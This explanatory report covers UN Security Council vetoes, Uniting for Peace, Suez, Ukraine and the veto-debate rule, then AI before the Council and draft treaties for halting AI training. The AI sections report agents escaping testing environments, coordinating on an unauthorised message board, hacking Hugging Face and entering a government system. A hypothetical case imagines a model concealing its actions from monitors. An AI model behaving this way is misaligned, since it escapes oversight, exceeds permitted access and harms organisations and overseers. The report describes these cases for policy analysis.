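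The Soviet Union called the resolutions invalid because a permanent member had been absent and the wrong government had cast China's vote. Supporters replied that the Council already allowed decisions to pass when a permanent member abstained. Article 28 also requires every Council member to be represented at all times, so a member that stays away should not gain more power than one that attends and abstains.

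Malik returned on 1 August, when the Soviet Union took over the Council presidency, and kept the Council occupied with procedural disputes for the month. On 6 September he vetoed an American draft condemning North Korea's defiance. He could not undo the June resolutions, but he could stop the Council from adding to them. After Chinese troops entered the war that autumn, the Soviet Union vetoed a draft calling on them to leave.

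### How Uniting for Peace works

Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, proposed that the UN General Assembly take over when a veto blocked the Security Council. The Assembly agreed on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. *Uniting for peace* (1950) has the Assembly take up a matter when "lack of unanimity" among the permanent members stops the Council from acting and there "appears to be" a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council therefore does not need to have determined first that any of these exists.

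If the Assembly is not already meeting, the procedure has three steps:

1. Any nine Council members (seven in 1950) vote to call an emergency special session, or a majority of all UN members request one. The Council's vote is procedural, so no veto applies.
2. The session can open within twenty-four hours.
3. The Assembly adopts recommendations by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so a resolution can pass with the support of fewer than half of the UN's members.

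According to Security Council Report, the Council has sent matters to the Assembly in this way eight times, and the Assembly has itself invoked the procedure five times.

The Assembly can recommend "collective measures", including armed force, but the 1950 text mentions force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not for a threat. Even with a two-thirds vote, the Assembly can only recommend such measures, because Article 25 binds members only to the Council's decisions.

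The Assembly has recommended the use of force under this procedure only once. On 1 February 1951 it found that China had engaged in aggression in Korea and called on states to support the UN's action there. Scholars disagree about whether the Assembly was authorising something new or endorsing what the Council had already recommended. In May it recommended an embargo on arms and strategic goods for China, but the Soviet Union ignored it.

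Governments no longer strictly need the Uniting for Peace procedure. The Assembly now meets throughout the year, and it routinely makes recommendations on crises that are also before the Council, although Article 12 appears to forbid this. It did not invoke the procedure, for example, when it created the body that collects evidence on crimes in Syria.

### Suez: British and French vetoes

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the mainly British- and French-owned company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed to attack Egypt. Israel invaded the Sinai peninsula on 29 October, and the next day Britain and France vetoed an American draft that called on Israel to withdraw. On 31 October the Council voted seven to two to call the Assembly's first emergency special session. Britain and France voted against, but they could not veto this decision.

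On 2 November the Assembly voted 64 to 5, with 6 abstentions, to urge a ceasefire and a withdrawal. British and French paratroops landed in Egypt anyway on 5 November. Meanwhile, the Assembly was setting up the United Nations Emergency Force to supervise the ceasefire, an idea proposed by the Canadian foreign minister, Lester Pearson. Britain and France stopped fighting at midnight on 6 November and had left by 22 December. Israel completed its withdrawal the following March.

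The Assembly got what it asked for, but the United States had more direct leverage over Britain. Holders of sterling were selling it, and Britain was using up its dollar reserves to defend the pound's fixed exchange rate. Britain needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but the United States would not support one until Britain gave way. The United States also withheld emergency oil after the fighting closed the canal. Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, warned the cabinet about the reserves on the day it accepted the ceasefire. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December, and a week later the IMF approved about $1.3 billion in support.

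The timing supports the financial explanation, since Britain and France landed troops three days after the Assembly told them to stop. Events in Hungary also support it. On 4 November Soviet forces moved to crush the revolution in Budapest, and the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution in the Council. The Assembly took up the matter under the same procedure and voted 50 to 8 that day to call on the Soviet Union to withdraw. The Soviet Union refused, and no other government could make it comply without going to war.

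Other pressures on Britain included a Soviet threat of rocket attacks and strong opposition in Parliament. France had arranged IMF credit before the invasion and was less exposed, but it could not easily continue alone. The Assembly still mattered because it set the terms that Washington then enforced. Britain and France could also hand over to the Assembly's new force, which made it easier to claim they had achieved their stated aim of separating Egypt and Israel.

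### The *Certain Expenses* opinion

The Assembly divided the cost of the Emergency Force among all UN members. The Soviet Union refused to pay, arguing that only the Council could create such a force. The Soviet Union and France also refused to pay for a later force in the Congo. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 obliges members to bear.

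In July 1962 the judges answered yes, by nine votes to five. They reasoned that Article 24 gives the Council "primary" but not exclusive responsibility for peace. The main obstacle was Article 11(2), which requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question on which "action" is necessary. The judges read "action" as coercive action, which only the Council can order. The Emergency Force was not coercive, because it had entered Egypt with the government's consent.

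The Assembly may therefore organise peacekeeping only with the host government's consent. Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967, and the force left shortly before the next war with Israel. The opinion also left some doubt about whether the Assembly may recommend the use of force. Some lawyers argue that the Assembly can encourage states to help a victim of attack defend itself, since the Charter already allows that, but cannot make an otherwise illegal use of force lawful.

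The Soviet Union and France still did not pay. Under Article 19, a member two years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the Assembly, and the United States threatened to invoke this rule. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly held almost all of its 1964–65 session without formal votes. The United States stopped pressing for the rule to be applied in August 1965.

### Ukraine: condemnation without a UN embargo

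On 25 February 2022, a day after it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft that would have deplored its aggression. Eleven members voted for the draft, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Two days later the Council called an emergency special session, its first use of Uniting for Peace since 1982. On 2 March the Assembly deplored Russia's "aggression" and demanded that it withdraw immediately. These are some of the Assembly's main votes on the war:

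| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Aggression, demand to withdraw | 141 | 5 | 35 | For |
| 12 October 2022 | Rejecting Russia's annexations | 143 | 5 | 35 | For |
| 14 November 2022 | Reparations and a register of damage | 94 | 14 | 73 | For |
| 23 February 2023 | Principles for a just peace | 141 | 7 | 32 | For |
| 24 February 2025 | Ukrainian and European text on a just peace | 93 | 18 | 65 | Against |
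| 24 February 2026 | Support for lasting peace | 107 | 12 | 51 | Abstained |

The 2026 figures come from Mehr News Agency's *UNGA resolution on Ukraine fails to promote lasting peace* (2026). Before the 2026 vote, the United States tried to delete the references to Ukraine's territorial integrity and to a "just" peace. Eleven countries supported the change, 69 opposed it and 62 abstained, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site.

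Russia did not obey the demand to withdraw, but the Assembly's votes had some practical results. The Assembly recommended a register of damage, and six months later the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, set one up in The Hague to record claims against Russia.

The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and others began imposing sanctions within days of the invasion, acting under their own laws and without a UN mandate. They froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted exports of advanced technology. The Assembly could have recommended sanctions, as it had over Southern Rhodesia, South Africa and Israel (Just Security, *The U.N. General Assembly’s Veto Initiative Turns One. Is it Working?*). It did not, probably because a call for sanctions would have lost votes. Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey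 supported the March 2022 resolution but did not join the sanctions.

Acting without the Council let the coalition avoid the veto and choose its own measures, but no other government had a duty under Article 25 to help. India and China bought more Russian oil, and Russia's economy shrank slightly in 2022 but grew again in 2023. Some trade would probably have continued under Council sanctions too, as it did with Rhodesia, but governments that kept trading would have been breaking international law. Lawyers also dispute whether states that Russia had not attacked could lawfully freeze its reserves, a question that a Council decision would have largely settled.

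### What the Council said in resolution 2774

On 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of the full-scale war, the Council adopted its first resolution on the substance of the conflict. The new Trump administration wrote the text, in which the Council mourns the loss of life, "implores a swift end to the conflict" and urges a lasting peace between Ukraine and Russia. Ten members voted for it, including Russia, China and the United States, and the five other European members abstained.

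The Council made no determination under Article 39 in resolution 2774, and nothing in the text was binding. The Council did not mention Chapter VII, call the war aggression or ask Russia to withdraw.

European members proposed three amendments. One, which referred to Russia's "full-scale invasion", received too few votes to pass. Russia vetoed the other two, which would have reaffirmed Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity (nine votes in favour) and called for a just peace in line with the Charter (eleven), according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Debates Russian Federation’s Security Council Veto of European Amendments* (2025). Britain and France could have vetoed the final text but chose not to. The Assembly had reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity the same day, so the two bodies gave very different accounts of the war on its anniversary.

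### A debate after every veto

Two months after the invasion, the Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote. Liechtenstein led the effort, and 83 countries co-sponsored the resolution, including Britain, France and the United States. It requires the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the situation. The government that cast the veto may speak first. It does not have to explain itself, but through 2025 every permanent member that used its veto chose to speak.

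The rule's Western sponsors gave up little by supporting it. Britain and France no longer used the veto, and the Assembly was already discussing Israel, the subject of most American vetoes, in an emergency session open since 1997. The rule also drew attention to Russia, which had just vetoed the draft resolution on Ukraine.

United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), in a table updated to August 2026, lists vetoes on 20 occasions since the rule began. Fourteen led to a debate under the rule, and none of those debates produced a resolution. The Assembly took up the other six in emergency sessions, some of which produced resolutions. Just Security's assessment in April 2023 was slightly more favourable. It counted one success in the first three cases, the Assembly's rejection of Russia's annexations in Ukraine, which came when an emergency session was already open. In the other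 two cases, North Korea and Syria, delegates criticised the vetoes but proposed no Assembly action.

No clear evidence shows that the rule deters vetoes. Russia's deputy ambassador said in *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a UNGA Meeting* that permanent members had used the veto 17 times in about two and a half years, almost three times as often as in a comparable earlier period. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of that rise, so it does not prove that the rule had no effect. Vetoes became less frequent in 2025, but no evidence links the fall to the debates. The rule also does not cover hidden vetoes, where sponsors drop a draft before any vote.

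Governments mostly used the 2026 debates to restate their positions. In April Russia's delegate said the draft on the Strait of Hormuz would have been "a carte blanche" for further aggression, and the American ambassador accused Russia and China of shielding Iran, according to Anews' *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure after China, Russia veto* (2026). In October the Assembly debated the veto that ended the Iran sanctions panel. Its president, Khalilur Rahman, acknowledged that the rule "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

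On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco mostly controls and the Polisario Front claims for an independent state. The draft, which received eleven votes, would have replaced the UN's peacekeeping mission there with a political one and endorsed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty, according to Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. Russia's draft, to extend the existing mission for a year, received three votes. The mission's mandate expired the next day, after 35 years.

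The Assembly debated that veto on 10 and 11 November. A week later Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, urged it to use its own powers to preserve the mission's monitoring work. The Emergency Force of 1956 is a precedent for an Assembly mission, but under the *Certain Expenses* reasoning a new mission would need the consent of the authorities where it was deployed, and two-thirds of the members voting would have to approve its funding.

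### Voluntary limits in 2026

Governments have also tried to persuade the permanent members to use the veto less. In 2012 five small states proposed a General Assembly resolution asking those members not to veto action against atrocities. The five states withdrew it after the permanent members objected and the UN's chief lawyer advised that it needed a two-thirds majority.

Two voluntary pledges followed in 2015: the French and Mexican declaration and the broader code of conduct. France has suggested that the Secretary-General could identify the mass atrocities to which the declaration applies, on his own initiative or at the request of about fifty states. The code commits any signatory serving on the Council not to vote against a "credible" draft to prevent or stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain supported the code on condition that it included the word "credible",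 which leaves a government free to oppose a draft it considers insincere.

By March 2026 France supported both pledges, while Britain supported only the code. Trahan (2022), in *Vetoes and the UN Charter*, argues that without the other three permanent members "there is no veto restraint". In September 2025 many governments wanted the Assembly to mention the veto in a call not to impede action against atrocities, but some permanent members had the reference removed.

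The United States has made a looser promise. Its delegate told the Assembly that it would refrain from using the veto except in "rare, extraordinary circumstances", the United Nations reported. Between October 2023 and September 2025 it used the veto eight times, always on matters concerning Israel and the Palestinians. It never defined "extraordinary", so it could claim that these vetoes were consistent with its promise. The French and Mexican declaration and the code cover only atrocities, so a government that had joined both could veto a draft on climate change or weapons in space without breaking either commitment.

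## Artificial intelligence before the Security Council, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the Security Council held its first meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). By the end of November 2026 it had held at least four more mainly on the subject, and none of them produced a resolution. As of early December 2026, no member appears to have put a draft resolution on AI to a vote, and the Council has not determined that AI, or any incident involving it, is a threat to the peace.

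### The first three meetings

Britain called the July 2023 meeting during its Council presidency, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia's delegate questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI, as Russia had previously done with climate change.

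The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the next meeting, in December 2024. VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good* reports that he said AI had the capacity to threaten international peace and security, partly because hackers could use it to make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace. His wording was close to that of Article 39, but a minister's speech has no legal effect. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, praised American leadership on AI governance, including the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject.

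The Trump administration reversed the American position. At a debate chaired by South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, on 24 September 2025, the American delegate said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The delegate also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he thought endangered progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. China asked for a consensus on global governance, while Russia spoke about the growing gap between rich and poor countries. Poland's president thought the Council could lead the writing of rules for AI in armed conflict.

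The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that some AI systems might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years. He said nobody yet knew how to design systems that would always follow instructions. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), any agreement would also need new technical means of verification because countries may not trust each other.

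On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term on the Council, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* says the four governments recognised AI's potential to change international security and acknowledged the risks of irresponsible use. The joint statement was not a statement by the Council, which would have needed the agreement of all fifteen members.

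### Escaped agents and the meeting of September 2026

France held the Council presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting for the 23rd, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. It was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people could lose control of it, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

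Recent incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had made that possibility less abstract. In July a large group of agents built by the American company OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-source AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an expert body that the General Assembly created in 2025, described the attack in a brief as the Assembly's new session opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics system in June. The agent had accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

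Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, spoke to the Council about the attack on his company. He said its staff had used a Chinese AI model to defend themselves because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

### Standards and reporting, or a halt?

The other invited speakers were Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Most of the four speakers' requests concern common standards and incident reporting. The table draws on *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

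| Speaker | Standards and testing | Incident reporting | Limits on development or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licences and liability insurance for developers | A common definition of incidents and a shared reporting mechanism | No system that could cause large-scale harm |
| Amodei | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways to verify commitments | Notification of incidents that matter to global security | No use of AI to develop biological weapons |
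| Altman | Common measures of capability and risk | Fast reporting, and secure channels for sharing threats | No system without strong evidence that it can be kept safe |
| Delangue | Global standards for monitoring agents | Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did | None, but wider use of open-source tools |

None of them asked the Council to order a halt. Bengio came closest. He recalled that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and answered, "They can." He wanted governments to agree that nobody should develop a system capable of large-scale harm, and developers to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it and before releasing it. If no developer could do so, this rule would stop the training of the most capable systems. But any developer could resume once it met the test, and Bengio spoke of licences and international agreements,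 not an order under Chapter VII.

Altman similarly said that companies should not build systems unless they had strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Unlike Altman, Bengio specified who must be convinced, which matters because a company that judges its own evidence can always decide that it has enough.

Amodei asked for the narrowest prohibition, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he presented as an example of something every country could support. The ban would leave companies free to train more capable models.

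All three company heads had commercial interests at stake. Large companies can usually afford safety tests that smaller competitors cannot, and Delangue's business depends on the open-source models he wanted more people to use. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. That confirmation is a better reason to believe the warnings than the companies' own word.

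### What the permanent members said

The United States opposed both a pause and international regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the speed of progress was "not a reason to pause its further development", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He accepted international dialogue but said it must not "drift towards global governance". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he told the other governments to legislate for their own people, as Americans would for theirs. He also pointed to domestic steps, such as working with AI companies on testing new models.

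China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and said technology companies should submit to regulation by law. He also accused "certain major Powers", apparently meaning the United States, of using monopoly to pursue "digital hegemony", and said AI should not become a game for rich countries. He supported international cooperation on safety but linked it to access for poorer countries and an end to American attempts to keep a lead.

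Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must remain in control of AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The deputy ambassador also said that international dialogue should be among governments and rest on consensus. Russia's ambassador has said that he sees no reason for additional limits on military AI, the Russian news site 72news.ru reported in November.

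France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged governments to write common rules within the UN. Of the five, France came closest to endorsing a slowdown, although Barrot did not say how anyone would enforce one. France also said the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise that they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

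Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for rigorous testing, for governments to be able to see what companies are doing, and for stronger defences against misuse. In *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, he said that Britain would seek a single set of global standards, but would do so through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" in the G20 based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his four aims, which include independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents, but not a halt.

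No permanent member asked the Council to find that AI threatened the peace or to order anything. Of the five, Britain and France most wanted international rules, and Britain took its proposals to another forum.

### A Council debate and an Assembly vote in November

On 18 November 2026, Council members' experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time as an informal group, Global Issues reported. Six days later the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Delegates discussed drones and disinformation as well as AI.

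Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as telling the Council that it had "a special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace and security. But for the agreements, he pointed to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly had created. The week before, about 100 countries had failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject than frontier AI.

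On the day of that debate, the General Assembly's Second Committee, where every UN member can vote on economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI. The draft supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue and affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The vote was 79 to 57, with Brazil, China and India in favour.

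Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Russian diplomats said there were 42, and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) and the newspaper Kommersant repeated that figure. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47. The higher number is more likely to be right, partly because the UN's press office is the better source. It also brings the total to 183 delegations, in line with the 183 and 184 that took part in two other votes at the same meeting, while 42 would bring it to only 178. This comparison is not conclusive, because only 165 voted on one amendment.

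The vote is a poor measure of how many governments want to control AI. Britain and the European Union, which favour international standards, objected to the text. Britain said the text lacked consensus, and the EU said it was an attempt to influence another UN process on digital policy before discussions there had begun. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December and does not appear to have voted on it yet. Even if the Assembly adopts it, the resolution will not bind anyone or restrict the development of AI.

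### Could the Council find a threat to the peace?

The Council could probably legally declare the loss of control of an AI system a threat to the peace, because Article 39 gives it wide discretion. The harder legal question is how well such a finding would fit the reasons the Council has given in the past.

That question has had little attention. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a 2026 paper from the Center on International Cooperation, lists the implications of AI for determinations under Article 39 as one of five gaps in the Council's work. The paper also finds that the Council lacks regular access to technical expertise and struggles to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI. It says these problems arise partly because the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors, conduct that investigators can attribute to someone, and threats that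 members recognise when they see them.

The paper is mostly about people using AI against other people, in targeting, cyberattacks and disinformation. When a developer loses control of a system, nobody may have intended the harm, so in that way the escaped system is more like an epidemic than an attack. The Council has already found, in resolution 2177, that the Ebola epidemic threatened the peace.

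Harm across borders should be the easiest element to show. In one of the 2026 incidents, an American company's agent entered an Australian government system. The Council doesn't strictly need this element, since it has made findings about apartheid and civil wars, but cross-border harm makes it harder to object that the matter is domestic. Severity is harder to show. The Council justified its Ebola finding by citing the outbreak's "unprecedented extent", and the intrusions into a company and a statistics system were far less severe. If escaped agents cut off electricity or closed hospitals in several countries, the Council would have a much stronger case.

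The Council can find a threat to the peace without attributing the harm to anyone, as it did over Ebola and Syria's chemical weapons. But without attribution it would struggle to choose measures. It cannot freeze an AI system's assets, so it would have to order governments to act, for example by disconnecting certain computers or securing a company's models. To do that, it would need to know which computers or which company.

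Investigators could trace the agents in the Hugging Face case to OpenAI, but they might not be able to trace a system if its developer hid the escape, or if it was an open-source model that thousands of people had copied. The reporting rules that Altman, Bengio and Delangue proposed would help. The source of the evidence also matters. In the Syrian case, Russia used its veto to end the Council's own investigation. No permanent member can use a veto to close the UN's scientific panel, because the panel belongs to the General Assembly, but its members assess scientific evidence and do not assign legal responsibility.

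The Council's decisions bind states, so it could restrict a private AI developer by addressing an order to the governments of the countries where the company and its data centres are located. It has often required states to control private actors, and its sanctions lists on Iran and North Korea include companies. The closest model is resolution 1540, which requires states to legislate against non-state actors. An ordinary AI company would probably count as a non-state actor because it does not act under a state's authority, but a government that had hired the company to build a military system could argue that the company was acting under its authority. A new resolution on AI would therefore need its own definition of "non-state actor" if the Council meant to cover work done for governments.

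The most difficult element is harm that has not yet happened. By definition, a threat may lead to harm later, and the Council has acted on that basis before. It did so in resolution 418 over South Africa's acquisition of arms, and in resolution 1540 over weapons proliferation, although Pakistan objected that the danger was not imminent.

Even so, those findings rested on weapons whose effects everybody understood. Nobody has seen an AI system escape human control permanently, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" in September 2026, but said in the same speech that the future "remains uncertain and debated". A year earlier he had told the Council to plan for loss of control even if the probability was small. A small chance of enormous harm is a good argument for precautions but a weaker basis for a formal finding that a threat already exists,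 particularly if the Council then used that finding to justify permanent duties for every state.

If the Council called AI in general a threat to the peace, it would condemn a technology that all its members use and would not indicate what states should stop doing. It could instead follow resolution 418 and identify a particular activity, such as training systems above a certain level of capability when the developer cannot show that it can control them. Such a finding would be easier to defend legally and would support a specific measure. But governments would first have to agree on how to measure capability and control, and in the autumn of 2026 Amodei, Altman and Guterres were all still asking for common ways to measure them.

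### Would it?

For now, the United States would probably veto such a finding. Kratsios rejected both a pause and global governance, and he called his country "the leader in frontier superintelligence", using the term President Trump now prefers to AI. The incidents that prompted the September meeting also involved an American company, so a finding based on them would put the United States in much the same position as Russia was in over the 2024 draft on space weapons. The United States would not have to abstain as a party to a dispute, because the vote would fall under Chapter VII.

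The Council could find a threat to the peace without giving any orders, as it did over Ebola. The United States would give up less that way, but it has objected even to dialogue that might lead to global governance. It might also fear setting a precedent, as Russia said it did when vetoing the climate draft. But the American position can change. Blinken spoke of AI as a potential threat to peace less than two years before Kratsios addressed the Council.

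China and Russia have not said how they would vote. Fu's speech suggests that China would resist any measure that froze AI development while American companies were ahead. Russia wants national controls and consensus, which are hard to reconcile with a binding order from fifteen governments, although it promoted such an order in resolution 1540. Either might support a text that singled out American companies, but the United States would have even more reason to veto it. The New York University paper predicts that the permanent members that are developing military AI will resist regulating it. It also says they do not agree enough even to create a Council body or a separate agenda item on AI, either of which would be a much smaller step than a determination.

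The Council would be more likely to adopt a finding about terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Such a finding would fit France's reasons for calling the meeting and Amodei's proposal for a narrow ban, and it would not restrict the permanent members' own AI programmes, just as resolution 1540 did not restrict their nuclear arsenals. But it would add little, because states must already prohibit non-state actors from developing biological weapons by any means, and it would not address a system that escapes its developer's control.

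A serious incident could change these calculations quickly. In 2001 the Council adopted resolution 1373 only seventeen days after the attacks on the United States, but then a permanent member was the victim and none was under suspicion. The developers of the most capable AI systems are mainly in the United States and China, so after an AI disaster one of those two governments might well have to decide whether to veto a finding about one of its own companies. Both accept that some AI incidents could threaten national security, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a bilateral channel, outside the Council, for discussing them.

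## Ways to trigger an AI halt, through the Council and around it

No permanent member has asked the Council to stop the training of more capable AI, but researchers outside government have drafted agreements that would stop it. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The paper contains a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty aims to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

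### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetical operations a developer uses, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It has three bands:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 operations to train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer must report the training run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
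- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no approval.

The upper limit was already below the frontier in 2025, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about three times as many operations to train its V3 model. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because each year developers need only roughly a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper limit.

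An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Either government could also veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates the inspections. Enforcement has four main steps:

1. A government that suspects a breach notifies the accused government, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days.
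2. The Executive Council can call for an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, member states may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware.

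The Security Council has a small role in this. Except in emergencies, governments should try other measures before a Protective Action, including trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The commentary says the Executive Council could also take its recommendations to the Security Council and the General Assembly, as the governing council of the chemical weapons treaty can. No step requires a determination under Article 39, so a Security Council veto could not stop any of them.

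But either the United States or China could still block a finding that it had broken the agreement, because the Executive Council decides by consensus. The other could then act alone, because any member may take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", and the Executive Council reviews them only afterwards. A threat to do this against a nuclear-armed country would be hard to believe and very dangerous to carry out.

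### A halt that waits for a warning

MIRI's limits would apply as soon as the agreement took effect. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Otto Barten's non-profit, the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed in TIME in 2024, would let training continue until AI came too close to escaping human control. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders at that point. The idea builds on "if-then commitments", which Bengio, fellow AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others had recommended in *Science*. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) developed the proposal in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would judge when the risk had become unacceptable.

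Governments would probably find this treaty easier to sign, since they would give up little until the halt was triggered. But it works only if evaluators notice the danger in time, and Scher and colleagues argue that no one can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. They add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive inspections.

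Governments would also have to believe the test results. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that a foreign government would need proof that the evaluators had tested the right model. They thought the science of evaluation was too young to establish many important properties of AI systems. They also thought most verification methods needed years of development, although inspectors with physical access to data centres could make up for some of the gaps. A conditional treaty therefore relies heavily on evaluation, which was still a weak part of verification when they wrote.

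Nobody appears to have published a draft Security Council resolution ordering an AI halt. The Center on International Cooperation wants the Council to clarify how AI relates to findings under Article 39, but mainly recommends regular briefings and better use of existing tools. Anyone designing a halt that uses the Council therefore has to draw on how it has handled other dangers.

### Six designs and a hypothetical case

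| Design | Who must agree | Whom it binds | If they deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh determination for each crisis | Nine Council members with no veto, every time | All UN members | Training continues |
| Standing resolution on the pattern of resolution 1540 | The same, once in advance, and again for any penalty | All UN members | The duty remains, without a penalty |
| Treaty body that refers breaches to the Council | Each state that joins, then a majority of the body's board, then the Council | Treaty members, and others only if the Council acts | The finding stands, without UN measures |
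| Halt that stays unless the Council lifts it | The Council in advance, and again to lift it | All UN members | The halt continues |
| US–China-led treaty with its own trigger | The United States and China, then each state that joins | Only states that join | Agreed limits remain, but new measures fail |
| General Assembly recommendation | Two-thirds of the members voting | Nobody | Training continues |

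A hypothetical case shows how these designs differ. Suppose a company in one of the five permanent members (the "host") is two months from finishing a very large training run. Independent evaluators test an unfinished version of the model and report that it conceals its actions from the people monitoring it. They also report that they cannot rule out a loss of control over the finished version. The company disputes the report, and the host government supports the company.

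If the Council needed to make a new determination of a threat to the peace, other governments would draft a resolution and the country hosting the AI company would veto it. The veto would block the resolution even if the other fourteen members voted in favour, and the company could continue its work. The host could say, as Russia did over Syria, that nobody had proved the allegation.

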